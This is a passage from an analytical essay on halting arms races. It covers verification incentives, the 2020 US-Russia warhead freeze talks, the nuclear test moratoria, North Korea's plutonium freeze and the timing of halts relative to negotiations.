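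*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλ*(*W* − *V*) − *k*

where *λ* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in one period, *τ* is the chance that monitoring catches an effort that has not yet succeeded, and *k* is the cost of the effort. *W* is what the state could secure once newly armed, *V* is what it gets if the other side catches and punishes it, and *S* is the surplus that the deal creates. The weight on next period's payoffs is *δ*. The right side of the inequality is the temptation to cheat, and the left side is the reward that a cheat can expect to lose.

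With *δ* = 0.9, *S* = 20, *k* = 1 and *W* − *V* = 100, monitoring has to catch a secret effort about 38 per cent of the time if the effort has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in each period, and 93 per cent of the time if that chance is 20 per cent. If new weapons would bring only half the advantage (*W* − *V* = 50) and the chance of success is again 10 per cent, a detection rate of about 10 per cent is enough. A halt between countries that already have large arsenals may therefore need less monitoring than a ban on having any weapons, because a few hidden weapons would make less difference.

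The second requirement is that inspections do not reveal too much else. A visit to check for banned missiles may also show where the permitted ones are, how well they work and how to destroy them. If the monitoring side learns too much, it may prefer to attack or to resume building. Suppose a deal needs a detection rate of 93 per cent, but anything over 80 per cent would tell the leader where to find most of the follower's missiles. Then no deal is possible, because no level of inspection is both good enough for the leader and safe enough for the follower.

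The model implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, a deal would be possible however quickly that state could build. The other side would see the breach at once and could respond as fast as it could have without a deal. This is too optimistic for a standstill, because if the leading state has also stopped building and let its production lines go idle, it may respond more slowly than it would have without the halt.

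The follower often has more to fear from inspections, because each missile an inspector locates is a larger share of a small force. According to a 1963 American paper that Coe and Vaynman found in the disarmament agency's records, the main Soviet objection to inspection was military, because access to Soviet territory might give the United States more targets and make a strike on Soviet forces more effective. When Moscow refused inspectors in 1964, it may have been hiding only the location and condition of a weak force.

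Inspections can also hurt a country that looks stronger than it is. At the disarmament conferences between the wars, Britain resisted them partly because some of its stocks of war material had fallen to what the Admiralty called "a dangerously low level". If France learned this, it might stop believing Britain's promise to help defend France against Germany. Large warships didn't raise this problem because they took years to build, mostly in the open, and the Admiralty expected to hear about any serious violation from spies or newspapers. Coe and Vaynman think this difference explains why the powers limited battleships but never reached agreement on armies or air forces.

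Iraq shows that a government with no forbidden weapons may still obstruct inspectors. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological programmes. But inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding weapons programmes and protecting him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people on inspection teams. In recordings that American forces later captured, he and his officials discussed the danger the visits posed to the regime. Washington took his obstruction as a sign that he had weapons. Its suspicion was reasonable, since Iraq had hidden much of its biological programme for years and planned to revive its weapons work once sanctions ended.

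The comparison between 1964 and 1972 is weaker evidence. American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960. By 1972 they worked better and officials trusted them more, but the balance had also shifted from a Soviet deficit in launchers to a Soviet lead. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge the deficit in a note, but the two cases can't show whether better satellites or a better position mattered more to Moscow.

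The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles shows that negotiators can sometimes arrange to inspect one thing without exposing everything around it. The Americans first asked for inspections anywhere, at any time. As a treaty came closer, they realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in the United States, and the CIA recommended no inspections at all. Inspection was also technically difficult because one Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, which looked much alike. American engineers developed a sensor for the factory gate that could tell the missiles apart by the size of their second stages without anyone opening the canisters. Soviet politicians came to suspect that their generals were more concerned with avoiding embarrassment than with protecting military secrets.

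In late 1983, the Pentagon asked a laboratory for ways to monitor factory gates. Work on particular designs began in 1986, and the leaders signed the treaty at the end of 1987. Rivals who want a halt to start within weeks can't wait four years for monitoring equipment. They can reuse equipment and procedures from an earlier agreement, if they have one, or limit the halt to activities each side can already observe. If they limit it, the competition is likely to move to activities neither side can observe. A neutral inspectorate might help by reporting only whether each side is complying, but after Iraq a suspicious government would want to know who employs the inspectors.

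The parties can also start the halt first and work out how to verify it later. In October 2020 the United States and Russia came close to agreeing to freeze their total numbers of nuclear warheads, which are very hard to count, but they disagreed over whether to settle verification first.

### The warhead freeze of October 2020

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. It was due to expire on 5 February 2021, but the two presidents could extend it by up to five years. Donald Trump's administration disliked it because it left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. The Pentagon believed Russia had up to 2,000 of these and that the number was rising. Trump's negotiator, Marshall Billingslea, told PBS's Nick Schifrin that the treaty covered about 92 per cent of the American arsenal and 45 per cent or less of the Russian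 one. If he was right, extending the treaty without adding new limits would have capped nearly all of the American arsenal while leaving more than half of the Russian one free to grow.

In October the Americans proposed extending the treaty for a year and freezing all nuclear warheads on both sides for the same period. Billingslea met the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, on 12 October and announced an "agreement in principle". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Status of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Talks* (2020), Ryabkov called a quick deal "an illusion" and said the freeze was unacceptable because it ignored Russian concerns about American weapons. On 16 October Vladimir Putin offered to extend the treaty for at least a year without conditions. Trump's national security adviser, Robert O'Brien, rejected the offer the same day as "a non-starter" without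 a warhead freeze, as The Moscow Times reported in *W. House Calls Putin Proposal on Nuclear Treaty 'Non-Starter'* (2020).

Four days later the Russian Foreign Ministry accepted the freeze, offering a political commitment to hold the number of warheads steady for a year provided the United States made no additional demands. The State Department replied within hours that it was ready to "finalize a verifiable agreement". Russia regarded verification as an additional demand, but Billingslea told Schifrin that it was "not an add-on" and had always been a fundamental part of arms control.

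Reif and Bugos (2020) report in *New START in Limbo Ahead of U.S. Election* that the United States wanted each side to declare its total number of warheads, including those in storage, and to accept monitors outside the plants that made them. The monitoring could begin later, but Russia had to agree to technical talks on how to introduce it.

| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Extend New START for a year | Yes, with a freeze | Yes |
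| Freeze all warheads for a year | Yes | Yes, as a political commitment |
| Declare total warheads | Required | Refused |
| Monitors outside warhead plants | Talks first, monitors later | Refused |
| When to settle verification | Before the extension | In talks during the extension |

Ryabkov said that Russia had already made two concessions, the one-year extension and the freeze, and that the Americans should now drop their demand for monitoring. In November the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, recalled the American inspectors who had sat outside Russian military plants in the 1990s and said there would be "no coming back to this system". By then Russia would accept a freeze only if it came without definitions, declarations, data exchanges or verification, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fate of New START Hinges on Biden*. The two governments had not agreed on what counted as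 a warhead.

The American demands would also have left gaps. Billingslea wanted to compare the number of warheads leaving the plants with the number coming in for dismantlement, which would reveal a change in the total but not whether the declared total was accurate. If Russia had understated its stock by several hundred warheads, monitors at the gates could have watched for a year without finding out.

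A year of secret production, though, would probably have done little to change the balance between two arsenals of several thousand warheads each. The United States could have accepted the freeze unverified for that year and insisted on inspections before renewing it. The two countries had made political commitments without strict verification before. Both governments had reason to worry about precedent, since Russia might cite the unverified freeze in later talks and any discussion of monitoring might establish the principle against Moscow's wishes. Billingslea made a similar point about precedent when he claimed that Russia's acceptance of a warhead limit "sets the floor" for future negotiations.

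Either government may also have used verification to avoid a deal it didn't want. Reif and Bugos point out that Trump's officials had waited more than three years to begin serious talks, and that Russia may never have intended to reach an agreement so close to an American election. Coe and Vaynman record earlier cases from the Cold War, when the United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have considered safe for itself, confident that Moscow would refuse. Trump lost the election, and in February 2021 Joe Biden extended New START for five years without the freeze.

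### After New START

Inspections stopped during the pandemic, well before the extended treaty expired, and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, describes what remained as "a hollow shell".

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing the numerical limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. His offer did not bring back inspections. Gulf Today (2026) reported that Trump did not respond, and the treaty lapsed in February 2026. In a joint statement in May, Putin and Xi Jinping criticised the United States for letting it expire.

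Putin's offer would have been a standstill of sorts if the two governments had used the year to negotiate. Each could have partly verified it by satellite, since silos, submarines and bomber bases are hard to hide. But neither could have been sure how many warheads the other had put on its missiles. Both had warheads in storage, and in 2020 American negotiators had threatened to quickly load more of them if the treaty lapsed. The limit of 700 missiles and bombers would therefore have meant more in practice than the limit of 1,550 warheads. ECFR thinks that even a voluntary three-way limit of 700 could become unstable without formal verification.

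Albertson proposes nearly the reverse of Putin's offer: a new American-Russian treaty that would provide for inspections and exchanges of information without limiting numbers. Both sides could still build, so it would not be a halt. But they would have a better count of each other's forces, and a later halt could start from figures that both believed. A follower that relies on secrecy to protect a small force might still refuse, and Albertson complains that neither Moscow nor Beijing has been a constructive partner.

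The dialogue that Trump, Xi and Putin promised in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 had no deadline or format, according to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*, and the leaders did not commit to a new treaty. China still held that the larger arsenals should shrink first. If the three governments stopped building while they talked, they would have no agreed figures to start from. The United States and Russia had not exchanged full treaty data since Russia's suspension in 2023, and China had never published the size of its arsenal.

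## Expiry and restart: who can resume faster

If the three governments stopped building and their talks then failed, all of them could start again. The harm to the follower would depend partly on how long the halt had lasted and partly on who restarted first.

In the simplest case, both sides restart at the same moment and at their old rates. In the earlier example, the leader has 100 missiles and adds 5 a year, while the follower has 60 and adds 15. Without a halt, they draw level in year 4, at 120 each. If both stop for two years first, they draw level in year 6. The halt only delays both programmes, so the follower stays behind for two more years.

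Those two years are worse than average, because the gap stays at its full 40 missiles throughout. If the follower plans to stop at equality, its loss ends in year 6. If it plans to overtake, then at every later date it will be 20 missiles worse off against its rival than it would have been without the halt.

Rivals rarely restart together. Suppose the follower needs 3 months to begin adding missiles again and the leader needs 12. In the nine months between, the follower adds 11.25 missiles, so the gap falls from 40 to 28.75 before the leader moves. In general, if the follower restarts first, the gap at the moment the leader starts again is

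*G* − *f*(*m*ₗ − *m*ᶠ)

where *G* is the gap during the halt, *f* is the number the follower adds each year, and *m*ₗ and *m*ᶠ are the years that leader and follower need to restart. If the leader were the quick one, it would add only 3.75 missiles in those nine months, and the gap would rise to 43.75. A head start is worth more to the side that builds faster.

A quick restart doesn't make up for a long halt, though. Three years after the two-year halt began, the gap would be 28.75 with the quick restart, compared with 10 if there had been no halt. The follower would recover all the lost ground only if the leader took four and three-quarter years to restart. After a six-month halt, it would be enough for the leader to take 21 months.

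How fast each side can resume depends partly on how many of its designers and test crews it has kept, since they find other work when they have nothing to build or test. Plants also deteriorate, and suppliers close. A government that has everything ready may still have to wait for a vote in its legislature, or may choose to wait so that its rival takes the blame for ending the halt. A government that has already decided to resume can prepare in secret while the other side still hopes for a treaty. A leader usually has more money and more plants, but a follower in the middle of a build-up may have newer production lines and people in practice.

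### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it had stopped testing nuclear weapons, and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished a series of tests, and the Americans were about to begin one. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023), a study of nuclear cooperation between rival powers, concludes that Moscow timed the announcement to its own advantage. Eisenhower found it "peculiar" to renounce testing straight after a series of "unprecedented intensity". Even so, the announcement put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive.

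American officials disagreed about which side a halt would favour. Ten days before the Soviet announcement, the deputy defence secretary, Donald Quarles, wrote that American bombs gave more explosive power for their weight than Soviet ones, had a wider range of uses and needed less nuclear material. He expected the gap to narrow if both sides kept testing. That is a good argument for a halt, but Quarles opposed one without wider disarmament measures and an agreed system of control, because the United States would have to limit its research and abandon some programmes. Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, thought a pause would help the United States because it was ahead.

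Both sides tested as much as they could before the halt began. Eisenhower went ahead with the planned series in the Pacific and told the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed American nuclear weapons, to add more tests in case he announced a pause afterwards. On 22 August he offered to stop on 31 October. The Americans fitted in another series that autumn. The Soviet Union, which had made its own halt conditional on American restraint, carried out 17 tests in September and October and two more on 1 and 3 November. Eisenhower overlooked the two late ones, partly because he felt there had been "more testing than thinking". Some of the tests that would otherwise have been held in 1959 had therefore already taken place.

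The talks in Geneva soon ran into trouble over verification. In January 1959 Killian reported that, according to data from the autumn tests, instruments could detect underground explosions only above about 20 kilotons (20,000 tons of TNT), up from an earlier estimate of 5. The Americans therefore wanted many more detection stations and inspections than the Soviet Union would allow. By February Douglas Dillon, a senior State Department official, was saying that the main aim was now to avoid blame for the talks' failure.

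Even so, the two sides came closer in early 1960. Eisenhower proposed a treaty that would exempt small underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. Khrushchev accepted the outline but suggested an unverified halt to the small tests as well, for four or five years. Eisenhower agreed to two years. The Soviet Union wanted the longer halt even though it was behind, which suggests that Soviet leaders either did not expect the halt to entrench the American lead or expected to be free to resume testing when they needed to.

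The nuclear testing moratorium was originally meant to last one year. In August 1959 the United States extended its promise to the end of the year, while the Soviet Union promised not to test as long as the United States and Britain refrained. When the American promise ran out, Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to test but would continue to abstain, which left the moratorium with no end date. He had also approved experiments with a nuclear yield equivalent to less than a pound of TNT. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

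Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned* describes the moratorium as fragile from the start because the nuclear weapons establishments were pushing hard to resume testing. That was true in the United States, where a member of the Atomic Energy Commission called for early underground tests two days after John F. Kennedy won the 1960 presidential election. It was less true in Britain, where Moore's *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962* finds that the government was very reluctant to resume and that neither the military nor the atomic scientists lobbied strongly for tests.

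Kennedy's advisers worried mainly that the Soviet Union might be testing in secret. In April 1961 the intelligence agencies reported that this was unlikely, because exposure would do Moscow too much political harm. Preparing to test carried less risk, since Moscow had not promised to refrain from it. Herbert Scoville of the CIA later estimated that the Soviet Union had been arranging the logistics since the spring of 1961 and that the main build-up in the north had probably begun in July. He said design work had continued vigorously since 1958. His estimate appears in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, a collection of American government documents.

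The Americans were also looking for a way out. In June, after Khrushchev told Kennedy in Vienna that he would accept no more than three inspections a year, Kennedy said that the main question was how to leave the talks so that the Soviets seemed responsible. On 28 July, McNamara recommended preparing to test. Moscow announced on 30 August that it would resume testing, and did so two days later.

The first American test followed quickly, on 15 September, but the historians Blades and Siracusa, whom McDonnell cites, judge that the American series was of little scientific use because the laboratories put it together at short notice and instrumented it poorly. The tests were also underground, where Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said it was hard to test effectively or quickly enough. The United States did not resume atmospheric tests until late April 1962, nearly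 eight months after the Soviet Union did, and it held them at the British site at Christmas Island by agreement with London.

The Soviet Union carried out about 50 tests that autumn. Time's *The Atom Decision to Test* reported that a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe found the Soviet Union catching up in many areas and ahead in some. The largest explosion, estimated at nearly 60 megatons at the time and about 50 later, attracted the most attention. According to the magazine, the more important change was that Soviet bombs now produced much more explosive power for their weight, which was the first advantage Quarles had claimed for American bombs in 1958.

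The moratorium clearly did not entrench the American lead, and its sudden end gave the Soviet Union several months as the only country testing in the atmosphere. It is harder to say how much the Soviet Union gained overall. Its designers had three years of untried ideas, so they would have learned some of what they learned in the autumn of 1961 in 1959 or 1960 if there had been no moratorium. Quarles had expected them to gain ground in any case. The United States also recovered quickly, carrying out 96 tests in 1962 to the Soviet Union's 79, by the usual counts.

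Officials in Washington still felt that the halt had left them unprepared. In October 1961 Seaborg wrote to the secretary of state to oppose another moratorium without controls, and the State Department's *October 1961* lists the letter. When the superpowers agreed in 1963 to ban all but underground tests, the Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support conditional on several safeguards, including that the United States stay ready to resume testing in the atmosphere.

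### North Korea's plutonium

The Agreed Framework, which the United States and North Korea signed in October 1994, froze a nuclear programme on one side only. North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon that could make roughly one bomb's worth of plutonium a year, and a plant for separating the plutonium from the spent fuel. It was also building two much larger reactors. It agreed to stop all of this under international inspection. In return, an American-led consortium would build two reactors less suited to making weapons material, with a target date of 2003, and supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was ready.

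The agreement stopped North Korea from producing more plutonium but left its existing stock in place. Some 8,000 spent fuel rods, containing enough plutonium for about five or six bombs, stayed in sealed containers in a pond at Yongbyon. North Korea also kept any plutonium it had separated earlier, which American intelligence thought might be enough for one or two bombs. It did not have to dismantle anything for years, and would finish taking down the old plants only when the new reactors were complete.

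North Korea did other work outside the agreement. It obtained centrifuges for enriching uranium from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and in 1998 it fired a long-range rocket over Japan. The other side fell behind on its promises, and builders did not pour the first concrete for the new reactors until August 2002.

In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme, and in November the consortium suspended fuel oil deliveries. On 12 December North Korea announced that it would restart its reactor. The inspectors had left by the end of the month, and the reactor was running by late February, eleven weeks after the announcement. North Korea claimed to have finished separating the plutonium from all 8,000 rods by the end of June. In January 2004 American visitors saw that the rods' storage pond was empty, and North Korea tested a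 bomb in October 2006.

The United States had no halted programme of its own to restart. It had already used its quickest response, which was to stop the oil. It could have bombed Yongbyon, but it had a few months at most to do so, because an attack would have achieved much less once the North Koreans had moved the rods or the plutonium elsewhere. Washington was preparing to invade Iraq at the time, and a war in Korea could have destroyed much of Seoul.

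The freeze mainly delayed production at the small reactor. North Korea lost about eight years of output and then resumed at the old rate. But the two large reactors decayed during the freeze, and North Korea never finished them. American intelligence estimated that together they could have produced about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for dozens of bombs. North Korea might not have finished them even without the freeze, since its economy collapsed in the 1990s and it could barely feed its people.

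Critics of the agreement stress how quickly North Korea restarted, while its defenders point to the plutonium it did not make during the freeze. A follower that expects a halt to fail can limit its losses by finishing its plants beforehand, because idle machinery deteriorates less than a half-built plant.

### Test moratoria without a treaty in force

The halts to nuclear testing that began in the 1990s have lasted much longer. The Soviet Union stopped in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992. France and China last tested in 1996, the year the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature.

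The test ban treaty has never entered into force, because 44 named countries must ratify it first and nine have not. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel, which have signed but not ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Yet only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested nuclear weapons since 1996, fewer than a dozen times in all, compared with more than 2,000 tests worldwide in the preceding half-century.

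By the usual counts, the United States carried out 1,030 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, while France carried out 210 and Britain and China 45 each. The testing moratoria have kept this gap unchanged for thirty years. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports that specialists agree other countries would follow if the United States resumed full tests, and would get a chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge. Killian argued similarly in 1958 that a pause favours the country that has already learned the most.

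China has the strongest grounds for complaint, if there are any. The United States can check computer simulations of its warheads against its larger set of test results, and has spent heavily on computers and lasers to do so, which the moratorium permits. The gap in knowledge may therefore have widened. But China signed the treaty, and it has since greatly enlarged its arsenal without a confirmed nuclear explosion, since a country can build many copies of a design that works. Further tests would help China most if it wanted new kinds of warhead, or smaller ones to fit more on each missile.

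Detection has improved greatly since the Geneva talks. Floyd (2026), in *Less testing was a choice. So is the future*, writes that the treaty's monitoring network can detect an explosion of 500 tons, a fortieth of the threshold Killian reported in 1959. Floyd heads the organisation that runs the network, so he has an interest in praising it, but it did detect all six of North Korea's declared tests. While the treaty is not in force, nobody can demand an inspection on the ground, and countries have no legal duty to share data from their stations.

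A slow restart may also have helped keep the halt in place. In the 2010s the US Energy Department estimated that it could do a simple test in six to ten months but would need two to three years for a fully instrumented one. As in 1961, the faster test would be less useful. A government that has to wait years for good results has less reason to break a promise in order to get them, provided its rivals are no quicker.

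By late 2026 that last condition looked less certain. On 30 October 2025 Trump had announced that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, which he accused of testing in secret. It was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that he had given the order to the Pentagon, although the Energy Department conducts nuclear tests, and that later statements from his officials did not clarify what he meant.

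According to Kommersant's *МИД РФ счел «туманными» перспективы вступления в силу запрета ядерных испытаний*, Russia said in September 2026 that it was still observing its testing moratorium. But Putin had warned that Russia would test if the United States did, and the government had told the defence ministry and the state nuclear corporation to prepare the Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya in case it was needed. Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization* reports that Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, cited suspected covert Chinese tests to justify preparing to resume explosive testing. China and Russia deny the accusations.

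The disputed tests would be very small, which makes them the hardest to detect. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after American warheads, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Better detection could settle some of the accusations, but it would probably not satisfy a government that wanted to test.

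No official nuclear power had resumed testing by November 2026, and North Korea's 2017 test was still the most recent. Floyd warned in an interview with Kommersant that one major power's return to testing could set off a "domino effect". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that the Shenzhen summit brought no plans for arms control talks. The moratoria therefore continued with no negotiations under way to replace them.

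If Nevada and Novaya Zemlya are equally ready to resume testing, neither country can repeat the Soviet surprise of 1961. But each can take the other's preparations as a sign that a test is coming and decide to test first.

### Expiry dates, dismantling and rights to resume

If both sides can restart together, an expiry date lets the follower know in advance the most it can lose. A shared date makes a simultaneous restart more likely, because both sides know when to have their staff and plants ready. As the bargaining example showed, a short halt also harms the follower's final terms less than a long one.

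The expiry date has to be binding, however. The 1958 nuclear test moratorium had an expiry date, but when it came nobody wanted to be the first to test, and the fixed-term halt became one that either side could end without warning. Negotiators can reduce this danger by making the halt lapse unless both governments formally renew it, and by publishing the preparations each may make in the final months. Even then, both sides may rush to build before the halt begins, as they rushed to test in 1958.

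Dismantling a program directly addresses the risk of a fast restart. If the fuel rods had left North Korea in 1995, restarting the reactor in 2003 would have given the country about one bomb's worth of plutonium a year instead of five or six bombs' worth within months. North Korea had good reason to refuse to give up the rods, because they were its best guarantee that the consortium would build the new reactors. Iran likewise kept its centrifuges when it suspended enrichment in the 2000s.

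Dismantling strengthens a follower's original objection. A halt that would have delayed it by two years could delay it by ten if it has to rebuild its factories first. The leader might dismantle its factories too, but it would still have more weapons, so it would have to offer something more, such as dismantling some of those weapons while the follower dismantles its factories.

The parties can also agree to require notice before either resumes, for example nine months. In the example, the leader needs 12 months to restart, so it is ready 3 months after the notice runs out. If the follower prepares during the notice period and starts building on the day it ends, it gains only 3.75 missiles before the leader starts building, and the gap falls to 36.25 instead of 28.75. A full year's notice would remove the head start.

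The follower might also ask for the right to resume alone for a while if the talks fail. After a two-year halt, it would need 16 months alone to bring the gap down to 20, the level it would have reached by the end of those two years without a halt. It would need four years to return fully to the baseline path. Few leaders would agree to that, though some might accept a few months in exchange for a halt they badly wanted.

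Notice is also easy to evade. The Soviet Union gave two days' warning in 1961, after months of preparation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which North Korea had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in 1993 but suspended it one day before the withdrawal took effect. When it withdrew in January 2003, it claimed it only had to wait the one remaining day.

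## Whether the halt must come before the talks

In June 1994 the Clinton administration said it would resume talks with North Korea only if work at the Yongbyon nuclear site stopped. North Korea agreed and froze its reactor before it had signed anything. Four months later the Agreed Framework made the freeze part of a longer bargain. North Korea gave up little by agreeing, because it had just unloaded the reactor's fuel, and in return Washington put aside its campaign for UN sanctions.

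Most followers find it harder to accept a halt before talks, because they would give up something definite for the chance of a deal. But if nobody stops until the deal is complete, both sides may have built so much that the deal they had in mind is no longer possible.

### Four possible orders

A halt can begin at several points, and each gives the two sides different reasons to finish.

| When the halt begins | Who gives something up first | Effect on trust | Incentive to finish |
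|---|---|---|---|
| Before the talks, as a precondition | The side that has to stop | Shows whether that side will stop, but not whether the other will pay | Weak for the side that asked for the halt |
| On the first day of talks | Both, if both are building | Each can watch the other stop, though they may disagree about what counts | Weak for whichever side likes the frozen balance |
| With a first, interim agreement | Both, in exchange for something | Each sees the other carry out a small bargain | Strong if the agreement expires and the main rewards come later |
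| Only with the final deal | Neither | Each watches the other build | Strong if the race is costly, but new weapons complicate the terms |

In the earlier bargaining example, the leader gets 50 a year and the follower 20 during a standstill, compared with 40 and 30 if both keep building. Making the standstill a precondition for talks therefore shifts 10 a year from the follower to the leader, and the follower gets a meeting in return. If the preliminaries take two years, the follower loses 20 before the real negotiations begin.

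Under an interim agreement, the leader can compensate the follower for the halt. Suppose it gives the follower 5 a year by easing trade restrictions. The interim payoffs become 45 for the leader and 25 for the follower, and if both sides settle to avoid further delay, the final terms move from 65 and 35 to 60 and 40. The follower is better off both during the talks and afterwards. The leader still gains 15 a year by settling, so the payment alone doesn't make it settle sooner.

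### Programmes that outrun the talks

The case for stopping early rests largely on what happened during the strategic arms talks of the 1970s. Herbert Scoville, a former government official, complained in *The Politics of Achieving Meaningful Arms Control* (1977) that eight years of negotiation had put no new limits on American offensive weapons. When officials first prepared their positions in 1968, he wrote, the United States had stopped adding missiles and bombers, and MIRVs were still in the design stage. By 1977 it had about 1,000 missiles carrying them.

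By Scoville's account, the Soviet Union also expanded its ICBM force to about 1,600, apparently as many as it had planned, and signed the Interim Agreement about a year later. If a halt waits for a final deal, the deal can easily ratify programmes that are already complete.

Even a signed deal may leave time for a rush of activity before it takes effect. In July 1974 the superpowers agreed to ban underground nuclear tests larger than 150 kilotons, but only from 31 March 1976. The United States had conducted three such tests in the previous three years. In the 20 months before the ban was due to start, it conducted 15, about nine times the earlier monthly rate. Weapons designers also used the coming ban as a reason to ask Congress for more money.

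Scoville thought negotiations also led governments to build or keep weapons they might otherwise have cancelled, so that they could trade them away as bargaining chips. The Pentagon had wanted MIRVs partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. After the ABM Treaty limited those defences, it justified MIRVs as a way to persuade Moscow to ban them. But once the United States had deployed MIRVs in large numbers, Moscow was unwilling to do without its own. The 1974 ceiling of 1,320 missiles with MIRVs allowed the Soviet Union to build a force it did not yet have.

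The cruise missile had a similar history. The United States had no strategic cruise missile programme in the early 1970s until the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, started one after the 1972 agreement failed to forbid it. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's chief foreign policy adviser, reportedly supported the missile as something to trade in the next round and did not expect the Pentagon to "fall in love" with it. By 1977 it was a major obstacle to a new agreement. Governments also use new weapons to win support at home for arms agreements. Nixon reportedly backed a faster Trident submarine programme to secure the Joint Chiefs' approval for the ABM Treaty.

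Some bargaining chips do work. The American missiles that reached Europe in 1983 helped bring about a treaty that eliminated them, and the United States gave up most of its planned missile defences in 1972 in exchange for limits on Soviet ones. But a government has to be willing to give up the weapon, and it makes this harder when it asks for funding. Legislators rarely pay for a weapon they think is useless, so officials tell them the country needs it. The rival hears this too, and the armed services start to plan around the weapon.

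### The halts that Nixon declined

Gerard Smith, the SALT I negotiator, proposed in 1969 that both sides "stop where we are". Each would keep its existing strategic forces and add nothing to them, so the negotiators would not have to work out how many Soviet missiles were worth one American bomber. The plan would also have stopped MIRVs before either side deployed them.

Timing mattered because satellites and radars could detect flight tests but not the number of warheads on a missile in its silo. A ban on testing MIRVs was fairly easy to verify until one side had tested them enough to rely on them. After that, its rival would have to assume that any missile might carry several warheads. The United States had begun flight tests in August 1968, so time for a ban was already running out when Smith made his proposal.

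Nixon told reporters in June 1969 that he would consider a moratorium on MIRV tests as part of an agreement, but that stopping unilaterally was not in the American interest. The Joint Chiefs and the Pentagon doubted that they could verify a ban, and Nixon and Kissinger wanted to keep weapons programmes active while they negotiated. Because the number of American launchers was fixed, MIRVs and missile defences were the main programmes that Moscow had reason to fear.

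In April 1970, a week before the talks reopened in Vienna, the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging Nixon to propose an immediate suspension by both countries. According to the National Academies, this would have covered both offensive and defensive strategic weapons. The resolution did not bind Nixon. He went ahead with MIRVs, and the Air Force began deploying its first missiles with them two months after the vote.

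In Vienna each side offered a ban on MIRVs that suited its own programme, and both governments probably expected the other to refuse. The American version banned testing and deployment and required inspections on Soviet territory, but allowed production. The Soviet version banned production and deployment but allowed testing. The United States had already tested its MIRVs and could have produced and stored them, while the Soviet Union still needed the tests.

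An early halt might have served the United States better than it expected. In 1970 the Soviet Union had about 1,300 operational ICBM launchers, some 300 fewer than the 1972 agreement allowed, and it was years away from deploying MIRVs of its own. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought more carefully in 1969 and 1970 about a world in which both sides had them. But Moscow never accepted the halt that Smith and the Senate wanted, so it might have rejected one even if Nixon had proposed it.

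### Agreeing on what to stop

Rivals may not be able to arrange a halt quickly before the difficult bargaining starts. They first have to agree when the halt begins, what it covers and how to check it, and all three affect the balance of capability.

In 1955, at United Nations disarmament talks in London, the Soviet Union proposed as a first step that the major powers keep their armed forces at or below their level on 31 December 1954. A British and French plan from the previous year had used the end of 1953. The later date gave the United States a lower ceiling, because it was cutting its forces after the Korean War, from about 3.6 million people in mid-1953 to about 2.9 million two years later. Western governments also wanted the Soviet Union to disclose its numbers and accept inspectors before the limits took effect, because they could not otherwise know how large a force it would be allowed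 to keep, whichever date was used.

In May 1982 Brezhnev called for both sides to freeze the number of their strategic weapons "as soon as the talks begin" and to limit modernisation "to the utmost". Tying the freeze to the talks avoided an argument over the date, but the talks were due to open within weeks and nobody had agreed what "to the utmost" would prohibit. If one side replaced an old guidance computer with a more accurate one, it might consider the change maintenance while the other considered it a new threat.

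Weinberger, the defence secretary, objected, as other critics had, that American weakness might invite a Soviet attack, or at least nuclear blackmail. In November the next Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, repeated the Soviet call for both sides to freeze their forces while they negotiated.

Supporters of the American campaign's comprehensive freeze expected the negotiations to go fairly quickly. The two governments had already settled many of its elements in SALT II and in earlier talks on a test ban, and a ban on all new missiles needs fewer definitions than a rule that allows some. Critics expected the details to take years. They noted that the Reagan administration had not agreed internally on how to verify its START proposal, which was less demanding.

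The freeze campaigners moved towards seeking a halt before negotiations. At the end of 1983 they decided to ask Congress to withhold money for testing nuclear warheads and for testing and deploying new ballistic missiles and anti-satellite weapons, as long as the Soviet Union stopped too. Negotiations on everything else would begin once this moratorium was in force. The National Academies report that the change divided the freeze's supporters in Congress. Some had voted for both the general freeze resolution and the MX, a new land-based missile, and could no longer support both.

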